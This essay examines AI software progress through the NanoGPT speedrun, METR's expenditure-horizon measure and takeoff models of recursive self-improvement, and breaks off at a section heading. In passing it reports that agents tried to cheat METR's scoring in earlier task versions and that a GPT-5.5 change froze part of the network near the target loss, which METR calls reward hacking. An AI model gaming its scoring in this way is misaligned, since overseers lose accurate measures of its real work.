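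Suppose that one year a better filter for training text cuts the compute needed to pass a school exam by a factor of ten. The next year, developers want models that can write software, which takes far more text than the filter leaves. They drop the filter, but a new training method makes the larger run ten times as efficient. Both estimates are correct, but multiplying them gives a hundredfold gain that applies to no model anyone wants to train. The filter still helps someone who wants a cheap model that can pass the exam.

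Many improvements do last. Developers still use Transformers, normalisation and mixture of experts in their largest models. But only part of each year's gain carries over, and it's hard to say how much.

Gains from separate changes can fail to multiply even at one scale. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes to the Transformer together, the individual results implied a gain of 3.55 times, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. An old component may look worse than it was because it doesn't suit the newer ones around it. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would do worse in a modern car than in a Model T. In the data experiment, better recipes gave a gain of 3.7 times and better data 12 times, which would make 44 times if they multiplied. The joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years.

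Sanderson and colleagues found almost no loss of this kind when they combined LayerNorm, RoPE and FlashAttention. The total gain was nearly the product of the separate gains. How well gains combine therefore seems to depend on which changes are involved, and the gains from a long chain of changes may not multiply.

### When a frontier figure applies to a smaller model

A frontier figure for a particular change is safe to use for a smaller model if people have measured the same gain at budgets above and below the smaller model's. Without those measurements, the formula roughly estimates the possible error as the ratio of the two models' budgets raised to the power b/a − 1.

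| b/a | Error with a tenth of the compute | Error with a thousandth | Error with a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | None | None |
| 1.2 | 1.6 times too high | 4 times too high | 16 times too high |
| 1.33, as for LSTM to Transformer | 2.1 times too high | 10 times too high | 93 times too high |
| 0.8 | 1.6 times too low | 4 times too low | 16 times too low |

A yearly frontier rate that combines many changes can be too high or too low for a smaller model, depending on how the developer trains it. If the developer trains from scratch on public text with a fixed amount of compute, the frontier rate is probably too high, because part of it comes from applying old inventions with ever more compute. Up to about 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.6 times a year is a better starting point than 3 or 6. If the developer can learn from a stronger model, the frontier rate is probably too low for predicting when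 it will match an existing capability, and a catch-up rate is a better guide.

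## What small public training contests can show

Most estimates of software progress compare finished models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, anyone can follow the research one improvement at a time, because each record comes with its code and a description of what changed.

### How the contest works

Contestants compete to train a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips in the least time it takes to reach a loss of 3.28 on a held-out sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Contestants can change the design of the network, the low-level code, the settings and the optimizer, which is the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training. The main track began with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. A second track uses a 350-million-parameter model and a lower target loss.

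Even chips of the same type can differ slightly in speed, so contestants rerun the current record's code themselves and report their improvement over it. In one recent case the official record was 86.10 seconds. The contestant measured 86.74 seconds with the old code and 86.22 with the new, so the maintainer took 0.52 seconds off the record, making it 85.58. Gains are now often this small, which makes noise a serious problem.

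### Two years of records

In April 2026, METR analysed the first 77 records, set by 36 contributors since May 2024. Training time had fallen from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, judged how deep each idea was and where it came from.

Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times as fast. If the gains multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs added only a further factor of about 1.5. A shallow idea can still produce a large gain, as in record 12, which got a 30% speedup mostly from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool.

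Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7. Ideas they adapted from existing work contributed 3.0, and ideas they invented contributed 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, when contestants were mostly catching up with published research. From January 2025 to March 2026, a third of the records came from inventions.

The 31-fold speedup is therefore a poor guide to how fast people find new ideas. It averages about 6.5 times a year, but most of the gain came by January 2025, when training time had already fallen to about 3 minutes. Over the next 14 months training became 2.1 times as fast, or about 1.9 times a year. That is close to the 1.6 times a year measured for small models in the data experiment, though the two rates cover different things. The contest measures time, so it also rewards code that does the same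 arithmetic faster. Everyone trains on FineWeb, so contestants have little to gain from better text, which was the largest source of progress in the data experiment.

Progress was also uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. Many of the new methods had not appeared outside the contest's code.

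Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but a random handful of recent human records would get similar ratings. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. The records don't include how much the agents cost to run, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed them. Comparing agents with people would require running the agents and tracking their cost.

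### How the expenditure horizon works

In July 2026, METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which human effort becomes more cost-effective than the agent on a given optimization problem. METR first measures how much the agent improves the training code at each level of spending, including the cost of running both the agent and its experiments. It then estimates how much improvement the same money would buy if spent on human labour. The horizon is the budget at which the two improvements are equal.

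The agent's figures in this example are invented. The human figures use METR's estimate of $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

| Total spending | Improvement by the agent | Improvement by people |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| $1,500 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| $5,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| $10,000 | 2.2% | 4.0% |

The agent finds the easy gains quickly and then runs short of ideas, so its expenditure horizon is $5,000. But a sensible developer would stop using it after the first $1,500, because the agent needs another $3,500 to gain the next half a percent, while people could do it for $1,250. The first $1,500 buys work that would have cost $3,750 in human labour, so the developer saves $2,250. METR thinks this saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but it is harder to estimate.

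If an agent's returns never fall behind those of people, the curves don't cross and the agent has no expenditure horizon. METR suggests one could then report the agent's cost per 1% improvement, as for people.

### What a 1% improvement costs in human labour

METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements totalling 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussion, which gave 10 hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, the model's estimates were too low by a factor of 1.58. Correcting for this raises the overall estimate to about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

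The 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, so the uncertainty in this factor alone gives a cost range of about $1,600 to $3,900. The true cost is probably higher than METR's figure. METR left out around 500 hours that one contestant had spent thinking and chatting about ideas in general. That comes to 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours of direct work on an average record reported in the interviews. METR also based the wage on a junior researcher's salary of $300,000 a year, which is low for people who lead research at AI companies.

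The labour needed for each 1% improvement stayed about the same as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which is surprising because ideas often get harder to find. The contestants said that the remaining ideas were indeed harder to find, but that their own tools and intuition had improved. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. In the earlier catch-up phase, when contestants could borrow other people's ideas, a 1% improvement cost only about $200.

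### The July results

METR had six models start from record 78, which was set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. It spent up to $10,000 on each run over five days, and each agent had 32 H100 chips for its experiments. METR kept the timer and scoring code out of the agents' reach because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their code. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, which METR equates to one or two human contributions. At METR's rate, $10,000 spent on people would have made training about 4% faster.

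The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human labour:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Horizon of Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

A tenfold change in the estimated human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, even though the agent did the same work. The improvement at a stated budget is a more robust measure because it doesn't require guessing how many hours people worked.

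The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and thought about 70% of the ideas were good enough to merge into the contest's code. Those ideas accounted for less of the speedup, roughly 60% for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5, so the useful gains were about 0.9% and 0.5%. His favourite was GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its training text. He rejected another GPT-5.5 change, which froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. That saves time in this contest, but METR considers it a form of reward hacking, where a model exploits the way it is scored.

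### How the measurement goes wrong

An agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps the best result will seem to make progress even if none of the changes help. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. Suppose none of them made any difference and a single timing typically varied by 0.5% at random. The luckiest of 650 single timings would look about 1.6% faster, which is as large as Opus 4.8's real gain. Averaging eight timings for every variant would cut the false gain to about 0.6%. METR reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times, and luck in the earlier timings didn't affect these new runs.

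Models may also have learned the contest's solutions in training. METR first started agents from record 12, set in November 2024, but Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named methods from later records. METR excluded those runs as evidence and moved the start to record 78. When METR asked the models about records after that point, none showed any knowledge of them. Developers could still have trained their models on the contest more generally, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does this.

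Starting from a later record creates a different problem, because the code may already contain the improvements that agents are good at finding. For example, an agent produced record 72. In the invented example above, suppose an earlier agent had already made the first 1.5% of improvements. If the new agent finds the same kinds of ideas, it starts on the flat part of its curve, where people make progress for less money from the start. Its horizon falls from $5,000 to zero even though it is just as capable. This could partly explain METR's low horizons, though only a few records before number 78 are credited to agents.

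The agents also wasted experiments. They had continuous use of all 32 chips, and experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient setup would cut costs without changing the horizons dramatically, which is plausible when an agent has run out of ideas. If the agent in the example could do everything at half the cost, its horizon would rise only from $5,000 to a little over $5,500, while the developer's saving would rise by a third, from $2,250 to $3,000.

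### Later models

The July horizons are out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Prime Intellect has since compared these and 15 other models on the contest's optimizer track. This track counts training steps instead of seconds, and contestants can change only the optimizer, the parameters' starting values and certain settings. The agents began at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The table gives the share of that gap each model closed.

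| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by its best run | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

The best results exaggerate the differences between some models because the runs lasted for different lengths of time. But even after 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed about two and a half times as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, the strongest model in METR's July runs. About half of Fable 5's gain came after the first day, so it didn't level off as early as the agents in METR's account typically do. There is no estimate of what people spent on this track, so these results can't be converted into expenditure horizons. Closing a gap that people have already closed is also easier than beating their record, especially if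 a model has seen how they did it.

Agents have beaten a human record on this track, at least for a while. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks in May, and both got below the human baseline of 2,990 steps. Opus reached 2,930. Yet GPT-5.5 managed only 3,234 steps in the later comparison, where its run lasted about a day and included 185 experiments. The two agents in May had made about 10,000 training runs between them, using around 14,000 hours on H200 chips. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost $42,000 for a record 2% below the human one. (The chips would otherwise have been idle, so the real cost to the company was probably much lower.)

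In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on a constrained version of the contest called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and METR (2026) used it again for Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) then judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on Mythos 5.2's strong performance in the constrained speedrun and on information from Anthropic.

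### What carries over to frontier research

The contest has a lot in common with real research on pretraining. Contestants redesign networks, write low-level code and improve optimizers, and a run takes less than two minutes, so other people can check the results easily. The optimizer Muon is the best evidence that the work can be useful outside the contest, since developers adopted it for two frontier-scale models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But it's only one example, and a person invented it. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

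Results from these contests may not carry over to frontier work, since some methods that help a model with 124 million parameters stop helping larger ones. The cost of experiments may matter just as much as scale. One contestant who tracked his spending on chips had paid about $3,000 over 18 records, or less than $170 a record, while an average record in the interviews took $3,600 worth of labour. Another told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." At a frontier company, testing a new pretraining method can take millions of dollars of training compute, so an agent that makes progress by trying 650 variants would do much worse there. It might do better on parts of frontier work where tests are cheap, such as making a finished model run faster.

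The contest also sets the goal, so an agent only has to reduce one number. It doesn't have to decide which problem is worth solving or check whether a faster model has become worse in some other way. Success is therefore weak evidence that an agent could run a research programme.

For a frontier company, though, a short horizon can make an agent seem less useful than it is. The horizon rests on the assumption that the company can always hire another capable person at the going rate. Suppose it can't, and an agent spends $10,000 finding a method that cuts the cost of a $100 million training run by 1.5%. The company saves $1.5 million, so it should keep the agent running far past the point where people would have been cheaper. This holds only if the method works at full scale, which the contest can't establish.

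The July runs also tested agents working alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers work with agents. METR expects people who use agents well to do better than people or agents alone, but it has no curve for such teams on the speedrun. METR's November pilot can't provide one, because nobody in it worked without AI. An agent that adds 1% by itself could still save a contestant most of the 20 hours spent on ideas that fail. The weak July results are therefore little evidence against METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

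## Whether takeoff models carry over to smaller systems

Results from agents working alone on a small contest are weak evidence about whether AI progress as a whole will keep speeding up. Forecasters study that question with takeoff models, which describe mathematically how fast AI capabilities grow once AI does much of AI research. Most of the data in these models comes from the largest developers, so the results may not hold for a university group, a small company or a small model.

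### The loop in three equations

A takeoff model joins the two ends of the chain from AI tools to capability. In its simplest form it adds two equations to the formula for effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

research effort = constant × (effective compute)^m

growth rate of software efficiency = constant × research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

The exponent m measures how much more research gets done as models improve. If m is 0.5, quadrupling effective compute doubles research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling software efficiency doubles the research effort needed to keep improving it at the same rate.

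With compute fixed, only software efficiency can change, and its growth rate is proportional to (software efficiency)^(m − β). Progress therefore accelerates if m is greater than β and slows down if m is less than β. Economists usually express this condition in terms of the return to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Here r is 1/β, so progress accelerates if m × r > 1.

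If AIs do all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it, then m is 1 and the condition is r > 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the same condition, but its r also accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 12% if r is 1.2 and lowers it by about 16% if r is 0.8.

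You can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input over a period of steady progress. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 for the efficiency of running models, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough, because tasks that only people can do would otherwise hold up the rest. This condition and the one on r both held in 49% of his simulations. That share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. He warns that the data are too poor to treat the 49% as a probability.

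*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts r at about 1, because software efficiency and research input both seem to have tripled each year. It calculates that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents launched, the actual increase has been roughly 9% per point, though it seems to be rising.

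### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a more detailed version of this loop. First, AI takes over coding, until an "Automated Coder" can replace a company's entire coding staff. AI then improves at research taste, which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once AI has matched the best human researcher, it does all the research, and the model covers its progress towards the limits of intelligence.

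In the model, research effort is research taste multiplied by the rate at which a company runs experiments. That rate depends on coding labour and research compute, and neither can fully replace the other, so extra coding labour helps less and less when chips are scarce. Taste doesn't have this limit, because a company with better taste learns more from the same experiments. If taste improves fast enough, it alone can make progress accelerate, which the forecasters call a "taste-only singularity". In that case, m in the equations above would be the number of times taste doubles with each doubling of effective compute. A taste-only singularity happened in 38% of simulations with the December 2025 parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters.

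The AI Futures Project states that only some of the parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The data describe frontier models and the companies that build them. In December 2025, the forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizons for leading models to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Other inputs include the growth of compute, staff and software efficiency at leading companies.

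The forecasters have revised the model twice in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then added two other ways to estimate the effective compute needed, by extrapolating either the leading developer's revenue or coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

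Kokotajlo's median estimates put coding uplift at 2 now and at 20 for an Automated Coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. At that rate, the excess would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19. His doubling time draws on surveys of Anthropic's employees, so its accuracy depends on theirs. The update also ties the model's capability scale to today's frontier, which has an index score of 161, rising by 15 points a year.

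There is much less evidence on research taste. Lifland's estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves rose by about 10% because of an evaluation that P-Zero Research had not yet published. The takeoff model also now simulates training runs explicitly, which makes takeoff somewhat slower because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from better training methods.

### Developers with much less compute

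The condition for acceleration doesn't depend on how many chips a developer has. If m × r is above 1 for Anthropic, it could also be above 1 for a company that has a hundredth of the compute and does its research with its own models. The smaller company would reach each milestone later and progress more slowly.

To build an Automated Coder with a hundredth of the frontier's compute, this company would have to make up the factor of 100 with better software. That would take two and a half years at Lifland's estimate of 6.3 times a year for software progress, or almost ten years at 1.6 times a year, the rate measured for small models up to about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The company works at a much larger scale than those small models, so the delay is probably between the two figures.

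Once AIs do the research, the amount of labour also depends on chips. A company with a hundredth of a larger company's chips can run a hundredth as many AI researchers and has a hundredth of the research compute. The December 2025 model assumes diminishing returns to both, so with its default settings the smaller company would get through experiments at about 5 to 10% of the larger company's rate, rather than 1%.

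In practice, a small developer would rent the best models available instead of relying on its own. Its researchers then get faster whenever those models improve, but making its own software more efficient doesn't give them better tools. For this developer m is close to zero, so there is no feedback loop. It also gets new models late, since leading companies use them internally first. A takeoff model fitted to Anthropic therefore describes such a company poorly, even if it describes Anthropic well.

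### A worked example for small models

Progress in small models may also have a lower r, since some methods save much more compute at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates, based on Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, that pretraining efficiency grew each year by a factor of 2.5 at frontier scale and 1.5 at small scale. We can run the same takeoff model with each figure.

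Suppose that research input used to triple every year. Dividing the logarithms gives an r of 0.83 at frontier scale and 0.37 at small scale. AI then takes over the research and at first makes software progress four times as fast, while chips and staff stay fixed. Suppose also that m is 1. If g is the natural logarithm of the old yearly gain and β is 1/r, the equations give:

software gain in the first year = (1 + 4g(β − 1))^(1/(β − 1))

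The table compares this with a case in which the AI researchers never improve, so m is 0.

| Old yearly gain | r | First-year gain without feedback | First-year gain with feedback | Pace after a year with feedback, relative to the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (frontier scale) | 0.83 | 4.1 times | 16 times | 2.3 |
| 1.5 times (small scale) | 0.37 | 1.9 times | 2.2 times | 1.1 |

Progress slows over the year in both cases because r is below 1, but the frontier figure gives a 16-fold gain and the small-scale figure only a 2.2-fold gain. Feedback nearly quadruples the gain at the frontier and adds less than a fifth at small scale, where ideas get harder to find so quickly that progress is almost back to its old pace after a year.

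The frontier result is also sensitive to its inputs. If the old gain was 3 times a year, r is 1 and software becomes 81 times as efficient in the first year. If it was 6 times a year, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about four months. In practice, software would reach some limit that the equations leave out. Tadepalli's inputs differ even more. Dividing two of his estimates of efficiency progress by his figure for research input gives an r of 1.15 for the overall pretraining trend and 0.10 for the gains that don't depend on scale.

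The small-scale r of 0.37 may be too low, though. That figure is based on the assumption that research effort on small-scale methods grew threefold a year, but much of the added effort probably went into methods for large models. If effort on small-scale methods grew only 1.5-fold a year, r would be 1 at small scale too. There seem to be no data on how researchers divided their effort.

The choice of m also matters. A model with 124 million parameters can't do AI research, so making such models more efficient doesn't produce more researchers. The column without feedback is the better guide for them. They can still improve quickly by learning from larger models, but then the feedback loop at the frontier drives their progress.

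### What ten times the effective compute buys

A 16-fold gain in software efficiency doesn't show how much better the resulting AIs are. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates the value of a tenfold increase in effective compute once AIs match top human experts. Greenblatt guesses that a company could use it to run three times as many copies of the AI at 1.25 times the speed, with each copy about 1.2 standard deviations better within a profession. (One standard deviation takes someone from the middle of a profession to the 84th percentile.) He describes the 1.2 figure as really just "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

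His evidence comes from several sources:

| Comparison | Standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that people take | About 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 6 |

Greenblatt's median forecast is that effective compute grows by a factor of a million in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. If each tenfold increase is worth 1.2 standard deviations, AIs that start slightly below the best people would end the year about six standard deviations above them. In the worked example, the first-year gain is worth about 1.4 standard deviations at the frontier and 0.4 at small scale. These gains are much smaller than Greenblatt's forecast because he expects about five years of overall AI progress,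 at roughly 15-fold a year, in one year.

The conversion rate could differ for smaller systems. Greenblatt proposes it for AIs that are already about as good as top experts, and it has no clear meaning for a model that can't do the job at all. The comparison of OpenAI's models also depends on reinforcement learning, which may work badly in small models. But a specialised system might gain more than 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase, as AlphaGo Zero seems to have done despite being far smaller than today's frontier models.

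Part of the difference comes from effective compute itself. Suppose a set of methods is equivalent to ten times the compute at the frontier, and the ratio of scaling exponents, b/a, is 1.2. At a thousandth of the training compute, the same methods are equivalent to only 2.5 times the compute. Even at Greenblatt's rate, that 2.5-fold gain would be about half a standard deviation.

### Whether small experiments can improve large models

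Research on small models could still speed up frontier progress if its results hold in larger models. A company with millions of AI researchers could then learn a great deal from experiments that use little compute. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, the supply of chips limits the pace of progress, however many researchers there are.

Some forecasts rule out a software-only explosion by assumption. In their model of time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues assume, partly for simplicity, that research compute alone drives algorithmic progress. Their forecast therefore can't count as evidence against such an explosion.

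Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer the question with data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the extra parameter in the CES formula, from how companies responded to changes in relative prices. Its value determines what happens to m when AI labour becomes abundant and research compute stays fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Eventual value of m | Condition for a software-only explosion |
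|---|---|---|
| Above 1 (labour readily replaces compute) | 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | The labour exponent, a | r above 1/a, or 1.8 if a is 0.55 |
| Below 1 (labour needs compute to go with it) | 0 | Impossible as long as ideas get harder to find |

Whitfill and Wu's study uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. When Whitfill and Wu treat total research compute as the input, they estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use six times as much per employee. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, and an intelligence explosion would be possible.

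The other specification replaces total compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Compute got cheaper, but frontier runs grew so much that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two specifications therefore lead to opposite conclusions from data on the same companies over the same years.

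One reason to prefer the second specification is that controlling for the size of training runs changed the estimate a great deal, which shouldn't have happened if total compute were the right input. But the data behind the second estimate are very weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. Once they control for training compute, their research compute figures add no information, and the estimate depends entirely on how headcount moved with prices. I would not put much weight on either estimate.

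In the second specification, extrapolating from small experiments multiplies the number of useful experiments a company can run. If it can learn as much from runs with a thousandth of the frontier's compute as from frontier-scale runs, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant multiplier speeds up progress but doesn't remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AIs would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones, a separate skill that none of these data measure.

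More efficient software might also relieve the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, both inputs double, and m stays at 1 even if neither can replace the other. This doesn't help a company that always experiments near the frontier, because it uses the saved compute to train a more capable model. It could work, at least for a while, for a company that keeps capability fixed and trains its models with less and less compute.

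### The "slow corporations" argument

Others have approached the same question with a thought experiment comparing an ordinary AI company with a slow one that has the same total compute but fewer researchers and much less time, say a week instead of a year. Anyone who expects the slow company to achieve far less must think that labour matters a lot even when compute is fixed. By the same logic, a company whose AI researchers fit decades of thinking into a year should achieve far more than the ordinary one.

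The argument assumes that adding labour helps about as much as removing it hurts. This may be false if companies already have roughly the right number of people for their chips. The slow company would leave most of its chips idle or run careless experiments, while the fast one could have far more ideas than it has chips to test them.

The sceptics' opponents argue that compute has historically grown by about seven orders of magnitude and remained useful, even though the number of researchers did not keep pace. Sceptics reply that experiments also grew larger. If nobody had run an experiment larger than AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, there would soon have been too few people to plan all the experiments. Their opponents think people could have used the spare compute to search automatically through huge numbers of small variations. The sceptics see no similar way for a company with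 plenty of labour and too few chips to use its spare labour.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as the frontier. Those who expect labour to matter argue that researchers have always been looking for methods that will eventually produce very capable AI, so the size of today's largest model has no special importance. Sceptics answer that many ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones. One sceptic guessed, without inside knowledge, that companies usually test new training methods with at least a hundredth of the final run's compute.

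Transformers and mixture of experts have kept working through increases in scale much larger than a hundredfold. This makes it hard to believe the extreme sceptical view, that everything researchers have learned so far would be useless for models a hundred times larger than today's. A more moderate version fits the evidence better, in which old gains mostly last but each new one takes more expensive experiments. Research on small models could then still contribute to the frontier, but less and less per experiment.

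### Why scale dependence can support either side

Forethought argues that scale-dependent improvements are evidence both for and against a software-only explosion. They are evidence against one because, if much of past progress came from using old inventions with more compute, progress at fixed compute should be slower than the historical trend.

On one account, improvements come in separate groups, each of which becomes available when training runs reach a certain size. Researchers gradually use up the groups that are already available, but how quickly they do so is weak evidence about what the next group contains. An intelligence explosion that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might therefore draw on many improvements that don't exist at 10²⁷ FLOP.

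Larger runs may also make good ideas easier to recognise. A new method usually has to beat an old one that people have spent years tuning, and a small advantage is easy to miss. Forethought gives the example of a world that had not discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a terrible implementation would stand out there, because it might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one.

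The argument for slower progress seems stronger to the extent that it relies on measurements. The argument for faster progress mainly gives a reason to distrust extrapolation, and an unexplored pool could also be nearly empty. The case for slower progress is clearer for a developer that stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, because no new pools open at that scale and many groups have been searching the existing ones for years. These groups still find improvements, as the speedrun shows, but a sudden burst of progress is less likely there than at the frontier.

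A cap on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than the usual efficiency trend implies, because some of that trend depends on runs getting larger. The AI 2040 scenario proposes slowing algorithmic progress while training runs keep growing. The growth would make that harder, because each increase in scale would make the next algorithmic improvement more valuable and easier to find.

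## Designing a test that would settle the disagreement

A test can change minds only if it could produce a result that one side would find surprising. This is hard to arrange because people can usually explain an awkward finding once they have seen it. In an example Toner and colleagues give, based on their 2025 workshop, someone who expects slow progress may point out that models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, and someone who expects fast progress can reply that the models will catch up once they have better software. Likewise, one person may see the growing share of tasks that AI can do as the start of an acceleration, while another thinks AI is just completing the easy tasks. Both sides therefore need to commit to predictions before anyone collects the data.

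### Naming the quantity and recording predictions

The protocol begins with both sides agreeing on a single quantity to measure. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR distinguished whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic from whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Safety rules also refer to different quantities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites a version of Anthropic's policy that sets a threshold of two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement is a model that helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career research engineer would. Anthropic's threshold concerns capability acceleration and OpenAI's is closer to researcher uplift, so a company could reach one long before the other.

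Each side then writes down a probability distribution for the result, because a single best guess wouldn't show which results would surprise them.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this step in a pilot with 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting many kinds of events. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* gives the results from August 2025. The main question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. That would be a threefold acceleration. If effective compute had been growing twelvefold a year, it would have to grow about 1,700-fold a year.

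The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18% when participants assumed that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement.

The medians support that conclusion only if AI succeeds. A person's overall probability is an average of what they would believe after a success and after a failure, weighted by how likely they think each is. If both groups gave AI a 25% chance of success, a failure would leave the experts' estimate at about 20% and lower the superforecasters' to about 5%. Medians don't have to follow this rule exactly, and METR warns that some of its figures are fragile. A better question would bring the groups' estimates together whether AI succeeded or failed.

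The pilot also shows that the quantity is hard to define. METR defined growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to scale up the earlier methods to match the later model, given about three months to adapt those methods. This requires deciding when two models perform equally well. METR asked forecasters to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' economic value from benchmarks and other investigations.

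A panel can consider abilities that no benchmark covers, but a real one would struggle with this question. Nobody can train a model with 2018 methods and a million times the compute, so the panel would have nothing to compare a recent model with. Economic value also depends on the alternatives, so a coding model may be worth less in 2028 than in 2026 because better ones exist, even though its abilities haven't changed. METR itself saw signs in participants' explanations that they had understood the concepts differently.

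The definition also counts acceleration from any cause, so a forecaster who thinks AI adds little to research could be right about that and still lose the bet. On Ho and colleagues' index, the best models improved 1.7 to 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. If Anthropic has since become 1.9 times as fast again, its current pace is 3.2 to 3.7 times the pace before April 2024. This comparison is rough because it combines two different indexes. The pilot's question also requires two full years of growth at such a pace. Much of the acceleration after April 2024 came with reasoning models, before AI was doing much AI research.

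In a practical version of the test, developers could train a series of models at increasing budgets, using one frozen set of methods. A panel would then compare work from a new model with work from the series, without knowing which model produced what, and decide which model in the series the new one matches. The available budget would limit how far the series could extend.

### Choosing outcomes on which the sides differ

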